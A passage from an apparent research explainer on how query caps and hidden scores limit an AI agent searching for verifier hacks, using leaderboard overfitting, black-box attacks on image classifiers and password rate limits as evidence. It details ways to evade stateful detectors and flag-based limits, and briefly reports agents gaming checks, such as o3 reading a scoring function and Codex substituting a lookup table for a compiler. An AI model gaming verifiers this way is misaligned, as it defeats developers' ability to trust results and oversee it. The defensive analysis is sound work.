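Accuracy on new items is still 50%, since all the answers were random. Picking the best of *k* random sets inflates the score much more slowly, in proportion to √(log *k*/*n*). The table gives the expected scores for a test with 4,000 items.

| Random submissions | Score of the best one | Score of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
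| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard gave the final submission a strongly inflated score, even though the submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. As a remedy, they proposed the Ladder, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

The counting argument shows that no attack can do vastly better than the vote with the same information. The vote uses only one bit from each score, whether it was above 50%. A set of answers chosen without feedback beats 50% by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2ε²*n*), and *k* bits of feedback multiply this bound by at most 2^*k*. The resulting bound drops below 1 once ε exceeds about 0.59 × √(*k*/*n*), and much larger margins are very unlikely. With 400 scores and 4,000 items, this threshold is about 19 percentage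 points, and the vote gains 7. Feldman and colleagues prove a version for full scores, where the threshold is higher by a factor that depends on the logarithm of *n*. They add that the same argument works for any form of feedback if one counts all the bits it reveals.

### When the attack works on software

This attack works even when the test inputs are hidden. Each submitted program can use a different formula to compute a pseudo-random "yes" or "no" from whatever input it receives. The final program can then output the majority vote of the formulas that scored well.

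Two features of ordinary software tests limit what an agent can learn from random submissions. The first is that most programs have far more than two possible outputs. A random guess at what a compiled program should print is almost never right, so random submissions score zero and teach the agent nothing. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. The second is a high pass mark. If the verifier reports only whether a submission scored at least 95%, random submissions all fail and the agent sees only rejections.

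An agent that already has a decent solution can partly get around both obstacles by concentrating on the items where it is unsure and choosing between two plausible answers. Feldman and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, an image-recognition test with 50,000 pictures and 1,000 labels. Their best attack started from a model that was right about 75% of the time and used 5,000 queries to inflate its score by about 3 percentage points. That gain is small for so many queries, but it could easily decide a competition.

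Inflated scores can also arise without any attack. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst following a common routine on data with 10,000 variables, none of them related to the label. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both the training data and a held-out set, then combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the held-out set both to select the variables and to test the result. An agent that tests many small changes and keeps the ones that help is doing much the same thing, so it can overfit to a verifier without trying to cheat.

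### Reporting several scores at once

Benchmarks for language models often report a separate score for each of several tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this can greatly reduce the number of submissions a test can handle while still keeping track of the best one so far. With one overall score and the best possible rule for reporting it, the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Under the best possible rule for separate scores, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions when users can weight the tasks however they like and the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of that logarithm. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

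With one score, the developer learns almost nothing from a submission that does not set a record. But when there are ten scores, a mediocre submission may still be the best so far under some weighting of them, and reporting that gives the developer new information.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. The attacker submitted random "routers", which sent each question to one of two language models, and then a final router that took a vote of the earlier ones. In one version, the attacker saw only new record scores on the overall average. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier router had done at least as well on all of them. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with the single score and 95% with the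 separate scores. On HELM Lite, the rates were 1% and 99%.

These were deliberate attacks that used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. But an automated agent could make that many submissions, and most test suites report the result of each test separately.

### Can a verifier answer adaptive questions safely?

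Theorists have asked how many adaptive questions a verifier could answer accurately if it added noise, rounded its scores or refused some questions.

Research on this question usually concerns statistical queries, which are questions about what share of a whole population has some property. For a coding agent, the question might be "what share of realistic inputs does this program handle correctly?" The verifier has only *n* test cases from the population, but its answer has to be close to the truth for the population as well as for those cases.

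If all the questions are fixed in advance, a sample of test cases can answer a huge number of them accurately. With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the sample is off by more than five percentage points on a given question is below 10^(−21), so it could safely answer a billion billion questions. The limit is far lower when each question can depend on earlier answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that, with *n* test cases, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about *n*³ such questions in the worst case. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about *n*², which nearly matches what known methods can achieve. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million questions for 10,000 test cases, and 10,000 questions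 for 100.

The proof constructs an analyst who works out which cases the verifier holds. The analyst's questions are based on fingerprinting codes, a technique for tracing pirated copies of films or software back to the buyers who leaked them. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each round of about *n*² questions exposes one case, and the analyst leaves that case out of later questions. After about *n* rounds, the verifier has almost no useful cases left, and the analyst can easily find a question that the verifier gets badly wrong.

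The theorem has three main assumptions:

- **Secure encryption is possible.** The analyst uses encryption to hide part of each question from the verifier. Nearly all computer scientists accept this assumption.
- **Each case contains enough detail.** The number of possible cases must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Programs and documents easily meet this condition. If each case is detailed enough, Steinke and Ullman show that even unlimited computing power doesn't help the verifier.
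- **The analyst knows the population.** The analyst knows what kinds of cases exist and how common they are, but not which ones the verifier has. An agent might know this for a standard type of programming problem, but rarely in full.

A software test suite therefore roughly meets the conditions, but an ordinary coding agent doesn't submit such carefully designed queries. The result limits what a verifier can guarantee against the worst possible agent, and a typical agent may never come close to exploiting that limit. The result also doesn't apply to a reward model, because its scores are not averages over a sample of test cases.

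Most test suites report the exact score on the same cases every time, with no protection, so the voting attack can inflate the score substantially well before *k* reaches *n*. Hardt and Ullman's theorem matters more for developers who hope that a clever way of answering will let them allow unlimited queries. Past a certain number of queries, no way of answering can guarantee protection, and developers need either a cap or new test cases.

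### Searching with comparisons alone

If the verifier only indicates which of two submissions is better, each answer provides one bit, but that can be enough for an efficient search. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies how to minimize an unknown function by adjusting *d* numerical settings. Its algorithm picks one setting at a time, uses comparisons to home in on its best value, and moves on to the next.

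How fast this works depends on how reliable the comparisons are. If each is right with some fixed probability above one half, the error can shrink exponentially, because every extra bit about a setting can halve the uncertainty in it. *T* comparisons provide at most *T* bits, or *T*/*d* for each setting. Jamieson and colleagues prove that no method can beat an error of the form e^(−*cT*/*d*), where *c* is a constant. The error of their own algorithm shrinks somewhat more slowly, with √(*T*/*d*) in place of *T*/*d*.

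The agent learns more slowly if comparisons become less reliable as the two options get closer. When each comparison is between two scores with Gaussian noise, the error falls in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Numeric scores with the same noise give the same rate. Replacing them with "better" or "worse" therefore doesn't change how the error scales with *T*, although it may change the constant factors and the dependence on *d*.

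All of this assumes that the function is smooth and strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads toward its single lowest point. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes later methods that handle noisy comparisons or functions with other shapes, but their guarantees also depend on structural assumptions such as smoothness.

A software verifier rarely meets these assumptions. Changing one character can turn a working program into one that fails every test, and two very different programs can both score zero, so comparing them gives the agent no direction. An agent may also reach a program that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. The guarantees are more relevant to a robot controller with a few dozen adjustable numbers, or to a reward model whose score changes gradually as an answer changes. For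 verifiers like these, hiding the scores but still revealing which submission is better should barely slow the search.

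## What do black-box attacks on image classifiers show about query limits?

The previous section gives upper bounds on what an agent could learn from a verifier. Security researchers have measured what attackers achieve in practice against image classifiers, programs that label the content of a picture. Since 2017 they have competed to fool these programs with as few queries as possible, so there is a long record of how search algorithms perform under query limits.

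In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can submit images and see the classifier's output but can't inspect its inner workings. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly, such as a picture of a cat, and looks for an *adversarial example*, a slightly altered copy that still looks like a cat to a person but gets a different label. If the classifier is a filter that blocks nude pictures, an adversarial example is an accepted error, because the filter lets through a picture it should have blocked.

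Researchers limit how much the attacker may change the picture, often by letting each color value move by at most 5% of its full range. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack needs a particular one, which usually takes many more queries.

### Attacks that use scores

Many classifiers return a score for every label, so an attacker can see whether changing an image made "cat" slightly less likely. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used two queries to find which way to move a color value, nudging it up and then down and comparing the scores. But its target, Inception-v3, takes images with 268,203 color values, so testing each one once would have taken over half a million queries. The attack therefore searched for a coarse 32-by-32 pattern of changes, stretched it over the whole image, and allowed up to 384,000 queries per image.

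In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used NES, a method that changes all of an image's color values at once in random directions, then moves toward the directions that improved the score. They estimate that NES takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods of the same type.

The Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is even simpler. It recolors a randomly placed square and keeps the change only if the score improves.

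### Attacks that see only the label

When a classifier returns only a label and no scores, an attacker learns nothing from most small changes to a cat picture, because the label is still "cat". The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), instead starts from random noise, which the classifier labels as something else. It moves toward the cat picture in small steps, undoing any step that brings back the label "cat". It adjusts the step size so that about half of the steps keep the wrong label, which keeps each answer informative.

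HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019, *HopSkipJumpAttack*) also works at the boundary between the right label and a wrong one. It tries many small random changes there, records which side each one lands on, and averages the results to find a good direction. RayS (2020) changes rectangles of the image one at a time and keeps a change if it brings the boundary closer. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) later compared the two methods in the same test.

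The table gives results on ImageNet. They are history by now, and the classifiers date from around 2015.

| Attack | Feedback | Goal and classifier | Change to each color value | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | All scores | Untargeted, Inception-v3 | No fixed limit | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Label | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | As small as possible | Mean 1.2 million | Not reported as a rate |
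| NES (2018) | All scores | Targeted, Inception-v3 | Up to 5% | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| NES (2018) | Top label and its score | Targeted, Inception-v3 | Up to 5% | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
| NES (2018) | Label | Targeted, Inception-v3 | Up to 5% | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Label | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Up to 5.7% | 1,000 | 50% |
| Square Attack (2019) | All scores | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Up to 5% | Median 11, mean 73 | 100% |
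| RayS (2020) | Label | Untargeted, ResNet-50 | Up to 3.1% | 328 | About 50% |

The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how much it is allowed to change the picture. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries because Brendel and colleagues let it run until it could get no closer to the original picture. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it needed about 4,600 to reach a looser target. ZOO and the Square Attack are also hard to compare, because ZOO's changes were much smaller overall than the Square Attack's limit allows.

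### How success grows with the number of queries

The Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on essentially every test picture within its cap of 10,000 queries. Half of the pictures took 11 queries or fewer, but the mean was 73, so the slower half must have averaged at least 135. If each query had the same independent chance of success, a median of 11 would imply a mean of about 16. The share of pictures fooled therefore rises steeply over the first few queries and then slowly, much like the success rate for the mixture of easy and hard tasks in an earlier section.

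A query cap does little against a curve like this unless it is very low. The attacks took a mean of 73 queries, so a cap of 1,000 would have stopped at most 7% of them. Stopping half would have required a cap of about 10.

Against another classifier, VGG-16, the Square Attack's successes took a median of one query. The attack begins by covering the picture with faint vertical stripes, which it chooses before getting any feedback. These stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the pictures where the attack succeeded, so no query limit above zero could have prevented those errors.

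The stripes work because networks of this type are especially sensitive to them. When Andriushchenko and colleagues started with random noise instead, the median for ResNet-50 rose from 11 queries to 26. They chose squares because these networks process an image through small square windows. Scattering the same number of changed pixels across the image raised the mean from 73 queries to 339. An attacker who understands the classifier therefore needs fewer queries, and limiting queries does not remove that understanding.

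Under a query cap, label-only attacks still produce misclassified images, but the alterations are larger and a person is more likely to notice them. HopSkipJump's median change to ImageNet images was 5.7% after 1,000 queries, 1.7% after 5,000 and 0.7% after 20,000.

### What hiding the scores costs the attacker

The three NES rows give the most direct comparison because they share a classifier, a goal and a limit on how much the image can change. The median number of queries was about 230 times higher when the classifier returned only the label than when it returned all scores. It was only 4 times higher when the classifier returned the top label with its score, so hiding most of the scores achieves little if one useful score remains.

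Part of the factor of 230 came from an inefficient label-only method. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by adding random noise to the picture many times and checking how often the label they wanted survived. Later methods use labels more efficiently. For a similar change to the picture, the label-only HopSkipJump needed roughly 100 times as many queries as the Square Attack, which uses scores. RayS, also label-only, needed about 30 times as many for a smaller change. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that current attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels, again a factor of around 100.

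This is consistent with the previous section, where replacing scores with comparisons barely slowed the search. A comparison still shows the attacker which of two cat pictures came closer to a wrong label, whereas the label alone is "cat" for both. A pass-or-fail verifier is like the label, so it should slow this kind of search much more than one that ranks submissions.

### How long a safe budget stayed safe

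Debenedetti and colleagues report that the original Boundary Attack took over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later methods cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In their own test, with changes of up to 3.1%, HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries and RayS needed 328. If a developer had set a cap of 1,000 queries in 2019 based on HopSkipJump, it would have seemed fairly strict, but a year later RayS would have beaten it on more than half of the pictures.

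Attacks that could see the classifier's scores improved at a similar pace. Bandits, a slightly older method, needed a mean of 727 queries against ResNet-50, while the Square Attack needed 73 under the same rules. RayS saw only labels and had a tighter limit on how much it could change the image, yet it needed only 2.4 times Bandits' median of 136 queries, so better algorithms had undone most of the benefit of hiding the scores.

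In 2018 one company charged about $2.40 per thousand queries for its image filter. At that price, a typical targeted NES attack would have cost about $28 if the filter returned scores and $6,500 if it returned only labels. An untargeted RayS attack, which is easier, would have cost less than a dollar.

Query counts for attacks that use the classifier's scores have changed little since then. In 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* still cites the Square Attack as a very powerful method that needs a few dozen queries, which leaves little room for reduction. Some newer work makes the task harder instead. *STROKE* (2026) alters only about 1% or 2% of the picture's area and reaches high success rates within a few thousand queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), which uses an image generator to make the changes, tests attacks with 360 or 720 queries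 per picture. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries. That is far more than RayS needs, probably because many of these attacks aim for smaller changes.

A cap set at a tenth of the queries needed by the best known black-box attack on image classifiers could therefore become useless within about a year. AI agents may well improve faster than these attacks did, since each new model can come with a better search method. A developer who sets a cap by watching one model search should expect to revise it for the next model.

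### Defenses that remember earlier queries

An attack that tries hundreds of small changes sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner suggested looking for this pattern instead of capping queries. Their defense records each account's queries and uses a neural network to measure how similar they are. If a new picture is too close to its 50 nearest neighbors in the record, the defense bans the account.

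An attacker can get around a ban by opening more accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) needed an average of two accounts for the Square Attack and 21 for HopSkipJump.

*Blacklight* (2020) closed this gap by keeping a single record of all users' queries. It rounds each image's color values, computes short fingerprints of many overlapping stretches of the image, and rejects a query if too many of its fingerprints match those of an earlier one. It often caught attacks within a handful of queries, and none of the standard attacks in its tests succeeded, a result Feng and colleagues confirmed. The record must be cleared about once a day, but *Blacklight* estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete an attack.

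Feng and colleagues then used the defense's own rejections to get past it. A rejection means that two pictures were too similar, so an attacker can use a few early queries to learn how far apart pictures have to be, then space later queries just widely enough to avoid rejection. On ImageNet, with Blacklight running throughout, success rose from 0% to 100% for NES, with a mean of about 10,600 queries, and from 0% to 84% for the Square Attack, with a mean of 173. HopSkipJump reached only 50%, so the defense still hindered some methods. But for every combination of dataset and defense in the main tests, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The extra queries would have cost between $1 and $18.

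A stricter similarity rule would catch more attacks but also reject more honest users, such as someone submitting consecutive frames from a security camera. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks such a defense can detect for a given rate of false alarms in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

This trade-off would be much worse for a coding agent. Honest debugging is largely changing a line or two and resubmitting, so a near-duplicate detector would flag the work that feedback is supposed to help. It would also miss the voting attack on leaderboards from the previous section, because that attacker submits random answers that have nothing in common.

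### Counting only the suspicious queries

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for systems that look out for abuse. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday photos, but a few blocked nude pictures can get the account suspended. They call a query *flagged* if the classifier labels it as bad, and they write the attacker's cost as

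cost = (all queries) × *c*₀ + (flagged queries) × *c*_flagged,

where *c*₀ is the small basic cost of any query and *c*_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

An attacker can make fewer flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Suppose there are 1,000 steps between a harmless picture and a forbidden one, and the attacker wants to find the step at which the filter starts flagging. Repeatedly halving the range takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Starting at the harmless end and moving one step at a time may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. An attacker who moves about 32 steps at a time until a picture is flagged, then goes back to the last unflagged picture and moves one step at a time, needs at most about 64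 queries, of which two are flagged.

This changes which attack is best. The table shows how many queries three label-only methods made against ResNet-50, with the same target for the overall size of the change to the image.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, an older method | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| OPT, moving one step at a time | Roughly 1.7 million | 686 |

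The modified OPT needs fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump, but so many queries in total that it is only worth using if harmless queries cost almost nothing. Attacks that limit the change to each color value can avoid flagged queries with far fewer extra harmless ones. Against a commercial filter for nude images, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while a modified version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If seven violations suspend an account, as they did for a day on Facebook, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents attacks that minimize the combined cost of flagged and harmless queries for any ratio between their prices, instead of only avoiding flagged queries.

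This suggests that a developer could limit only the suspicious submissions to a verifier, but deciding which ones are suspicious is difficult. An ordinary user of a photo site rarely uploads anything that the filter blocks, but an honest coding agent often fails tests, so a cap on failures would also restrict honest work. A cap on clearer warning signs, such as a program that recognizes the test inputs, would do less damage, but the developer would need a way to detect those signs.

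### Do programs and proofs behave like images?

Image attacks work because a small change to a picture usually changes the score only slightly, and because nearly every picture has a misclassified one close by. ZOO is guaranteed to make progress only if the score varies smoothly. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that the number of queries HopSkipJump needs depends on image size and the smoothness of the decision boundary.

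Even slight rounding of the attacker's inputs seems to make the attacks harder. Most experiments let the attacker submit color values with many decimal places, but ordinary image files have only 256 levels per color. Against the commercial filter, Debenedetti and colleagues had to use whole levels. They aimed for changes of 32 levels, which people can notice, compared with 8 in their other tests. They attribute the difficulty to the rounding, though the filter may also have been a better classifier.

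Programs are far rougher than that, as the previous section explained, and nobody has shown that a failing program usually has an accepted one nearby. Against a sound proof checker, such an attack can't find anything. The query counts in this section are therefore very weak evidence of how many tries a coding agent needs to find a hack. They are more relevant to reward models and AI judges, which are neural networks like the image classifiers, although text consists of separate words and can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

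Label-only attacks also need an accepted input to start from. Someone attacking a photo filter can use any ordinary photo. A coding agent on a hard task may have every program rejected, which leaves it no boundary to follow. If it has an accepted program, it has usually already solved the task or found a hack.

In other ways the coding agent has an easier job. The image attacker must stay close to the original picture, but an agent can submit any program. Codex's lookup table had almost nothing in common with the compiler it replaced. Codex also needed no verdicts to write it, much as the Square Attack's stripes often succeed on the first query.

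## What does password guessing show about rationing tries?

A login page is also a verifier. It accepts or rejects a password without giving a score, and it wrongly accepts anyone else who guesses the account owner's password. Websites have long limited guesses, so there is plenty of experience with the simplest kind of query budget, a cap on failed tries.

### Guessing with and without a limit

In *online guessing*, the attacker types guesses into the real login page. The server counts the failures and can refuse further attempts after too many.

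Careful websites store hashes instead of passwords. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In *offline guessing*, an attacker steals the file of hashes, scrambles each guess on another computer, and looks for a match. The server takes no part in this, so its limit on failed guesses no longer matters.

Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, write that a password is probably safe from online guessing if it can survive a million guesses. If the password file is lost and attackers can guess offline, it would have to survive about 10^14, or about 100 million times as many. They also find that offline attacks are possible in far fewer situations than people generally believe, and in only a minority of the breaches reported at the time.

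### How far the first guesses go

In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau (2012) studied the passwords of 69 million Yahoo users who logged in over two days in 2011. Software scrambled every password with a secret key, which Bonneau destroyed before the analysis. He could therefore count how many people shared each password but could not see the password itself.

Rank the passwords from most to least common, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of accounts that use the password at rank *i*. An attacker who knows the ranking should try the passwords in that order. Bonneau uses two measures of how well this works:

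- The *β-success-rate* is the share of accounts an attacker breaks with at most β guesses on each, or *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_β.
- The *α-work-factor* is the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks at least a share α of the accounts.

The success rate suits online guessing, where the website chooses β, and the work factor suits offline guessing, where the attacker decides when to stop. Bonneau reports most results in bits, and the following table shows them converted back into guesses.

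| Guesses per account | Accounts broken | Average popularity of the passwords added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1 account in 93 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | About 7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 55,000 | 25% | 1 in 300,000 |
| 2.1 million | 50% | 1 in 8 million |
| 106 million | 75% | 1 in 400 million |

Bonneau's rounded rule of thumb is that ten guesses break "around 1%" of accounts. The last two rows depend on a fitted curve, because 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else in the data used.

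This pattern loosely resembles Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in a language. In its simplest form, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Each tenfold increase in guesses would then break roughly the same additional share of accounts, but passwords don't fit this very well. Between 10 and 1,000 guesses, a tenfold increase adds less than 3 percentage points, while beyond 55,000 it adds about 15. Even so, the value of each guess falls steeply all the way down the list.

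The first guess is hard to defend against with a cap. Guessing only the most common password breaks into 59% as many accounts as guessing the ten most common, so cutting the cap from ten guesses to one would prevent only 41% of the break-ins. If every guess were equally likely to succeed, as in the formula for independent tries, the same cut would prevent about 90%.

To guard against an attacker's first guesses, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* tells websites to reject any new password on a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones. The list should be long enough to cover what an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit. NIST adds that a much longer list has little benefit, since the limit already protects against later guesses. A developer could likewise fix the hacks that agents try first and rely on a query cap for the obscure ones.

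### What the attacker already knows

The table assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the account's owner. In *Targeted online password guessing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested an attacker who has 100 guesses and knows personal details such as the victim's name and birthday. This attacker succeeded against about 20% of ordinary users, according to the blog Ride the Lightning. Reaching 50% took a million guesses. By contrast, 100 guesses from the general ranking would break between 2% and 7% of the Yahoo accounts.

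When the attacker also had the victim's password from another site, 100 guesses were enough to find the passwords of over 73% of ordinary users and over 32% of security-conscious ones. Much of this is probably due to people who reuse a password unchanged. In *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Li and Wang (2026) looked only at users whose two passwords differed. Their program learns how people modify an old password, such as turning "Shark0301" into "shark03" or, less obviously, "Bear11". Within 100 guesses, it found the second password for 25% of ordinary users and 10% of security-conscious ones.

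Language models have improved these attacks, but not dramatically. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) adapted general language models to guess passwords and gave them personal details about each victim. The models guessed the passwords of 13% to 32% of ordinary users within 100 tries, depending on the dataset. That was 15% to 46% more than the best earlier method.

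In *When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025), three models without this special training guessed fewer than 1.5% of passwords within ten tries, while older techniques guessed 17% to 31%. But the models were tiny and the user profiles were invented, so the result is very weak evidence about current models. Language models may make a bigger difference by researching the victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that a language model could collect personal details from social media by itself, which would make it cheap to tailor guesses to many people.

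New password-guessing methods typically improve success by tens of percent. Attacks on image classifiers improved much faster, probably because a rejected password reveals almost nothing, so a password attacker can improve only by starting with better guesses. If the same is true of AI agents, a cap on plain pass-or-fail verdicts should remain fairly effective against better search algorithms, but not against a new model with more information about how verifiers fail.

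### Why NIST allows 100 failures

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts to log in to an account with a given method, such as a password. The website must then disable that method until the user sets it up again. US agencies may choose a lower limit. According to *Pass2Edit* (2023), a paper on guessing modified passwords, 65% of top sites use rate limits, lockouts or similar measures.

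NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering a locked account. It gives the example of a six-digit code from a phone or a small device. Each guess has a one-in-a-million chance, so 100 guesses succeed 0.01% of the time. But if the attacker knows the victim's personal details, 100 guesses at a password succeed about 20% of the time, or 2,000 times as often. Judging whether a query budget is safe therefore requires an estimate of how good the first guesses will be.

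The limit also allows more guesses than it seems to, because NIST recommends that a site reset its count of failures when the owner logs in. An attacker who stops at 99 failures can start again after the owner's next login. If the owner logs in every day, the attacker gets about 36,000 guesses a year.

NIST is stricter about codes sent to a phone, where requesting a new code must not reset the count of failures. The same precaution makes sense for agents, because a query budget limits very little if restarting the agent or opening a new session resets it.

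### Spreading guesses over many accounts

A limit on each account doesn't limit the total number of guesses. Suppose an attacker has a million guesses and doesn't care whose account they break into. At the rates in Bonneau's data, trying the most common password once on each of a million accounts would break into about 10,800 of them. Using 100 guesses on each of 10,000 accounts would break into between 200 and 700. Spreading the guesses out would therefore break into at least 15 times as many accounts, and each account would record at most one failure, which looks like a typing mistake.

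The attacker doesn't need to know much about the users either. Bonneau took the 1,000 most common passwords among speakers of one language and tested them on speakers of another. The worst match, a Vietnamese list used against French speakers, broke about a fifth as many accounts as the French list did. The list for the users' own language never broke more than 2.2 times as many accounts as a single worldwide list.

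To notice this kind of attack, a website has to compare failures across accounts, such as by looking for many failures from the same internet address. *Blacklight* did the same for image classifiers by keeping one record of all users' queries. This approach has the same weakness, since an attacker can use many addresses.

### Locking out the owner

Anyone who knows a username can lock out the account's owner by deliberately entering 100 wrong passwords. NIST suggests several ways to reduce this risk. A site can require a test that is hard for bots before each attempt, or impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as failures accumulate. It can also consider whether the location, timing and browser fit the owner's usual behavior.

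Most automatic lockouts are temporary because attackers could otherwise use them to deny service to legitimate users, according to a NIST security standard reproduced by CSF Tools. But the attacker can guess again when a temporary lockout ends. Lancaster University (2016) reported that the NIST limit was then 100 attempts in 30 days, which would have allowed about 1,200 guesses a year.

### Why verifiers are harder to protect

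Passwords have three features that make a cap work unusually well, and most verifiers for AI agents lack all of them.

A password guess earns no partial credit. A random eight-character password made from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a standard keyboard is one of about 6 quadrillion possibilities. If the login page revealed how many characters at the start of each guess were right, an attacker could work out one character at a time and would need at most 752 guesses. NIST requires sites to check the whole password and forbids hints to anyone who hasn't logged in.

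Learning even a little about a password helps an attacker guess it. Zou, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character*, studied attackers who had learned part of a password by watching or listening to someone type it. For an attacker who already had the victim's personal details, knowing the password's length raised the success rate within ten guesses by between 47% and 82%. Knowing one character as well generally doubled the rate, to between 7% and 29%. A test suite that reports each test separately reveals far more than this on every submission, so the password results are weak evidence of how long such a suite can withstand search.

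Another difference is that an account normally has one password, while a test suite may accept an enormous number of wrong programs. The lookup table that replaced the compiler in SpecBench, for example, would have passed in many other forms. This makes a blind guess more likely to succeed. It also makes a blocklist less effective, because banning one hack leaves its variants available.

Honest agents need more tries than honest people logging in, and this difference matters most for setting a cap. Someone who mistypes their password 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about once in 10 billion logins, and people who forget their passwords can reset them. But an honest agent that solves a task on 20% of its tries will fail ten times in a row 11% of the time. Ten wrong passwords are therefore decent evidence of an attack, while ten failed test runs are an ordinary part of debugging.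 A website can choose a cap that blocks most attackers and almost never affects honest users, but a developer may find that no cap does both for agents.

### When the agent has its own copy of the verifier

A local copy of the verifier is an agent's equivalent of a stolen hash file. If the agent can run the tests on its own machine, a cap on official submissions doesn't limit its search, because it can try thousands of programs privately and submit only the one that passes. The same applies if it can download the reward model or read the scoring function, as o3 could in METR's RE-Bench tasks.

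Password attackers don't usually have a stolen hash file, but coding agents normally have local copies of the tests because they can hardly debug without running them. A developer who wants to limit queries therefore has to decide which checks the agent may run freely and which to keep outside its environment.

Some password defenses also help after the hashes have been stolen. NIST requires sites to use a hashing method that makes each guess take a lot of computation, and to add a random salt to each password so that two people with the same password normally get different hashes. These measures slow the attacker, but Bonneau concludes that no practical amount of extra computing can protect a large share of accounts from an offline search. A test suite that takes an hour to run would slow an agent in much the same way, but it would slow honest work just as much.

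NIST also recommends mixing a secret key into the password hash and storing the key separately, preferably in protected hardware. An attacker who steals the password file but not the key can't use the file to check guesses. The closest equivalent for an agent is a verifier on a separate machine, where the agent can't reach the test inputs or the reward model.

This protects a verifier less completely than it protects a password. An attacker with only a rough idea of the secret key can't check any guesses, but an agent with only a rough idea of the hidden tests can write similar ones from the task description. A program that exploits a weakness in the agent's tests may well pass the hidden ones too. However, an honest agent can also use its own tests to improve its work without querying the verifier.

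### When many agents share the work

If a developer gives each agent its own query budget, running many agents in parallel has much the same effect as spreading password guesses over many accounts. If each try has a 0.1% chance of finding a hack, as in the earlier example, an agent with ten tries rarely finds one. But if 100 such agents work on the same task and the developer keeps any output that passes, together they have 1,000 tries and find a hack 63% of the time, though no agent exceeds its limit. This calculation assumes that the agents don't communicate; a later section covers agents that do.

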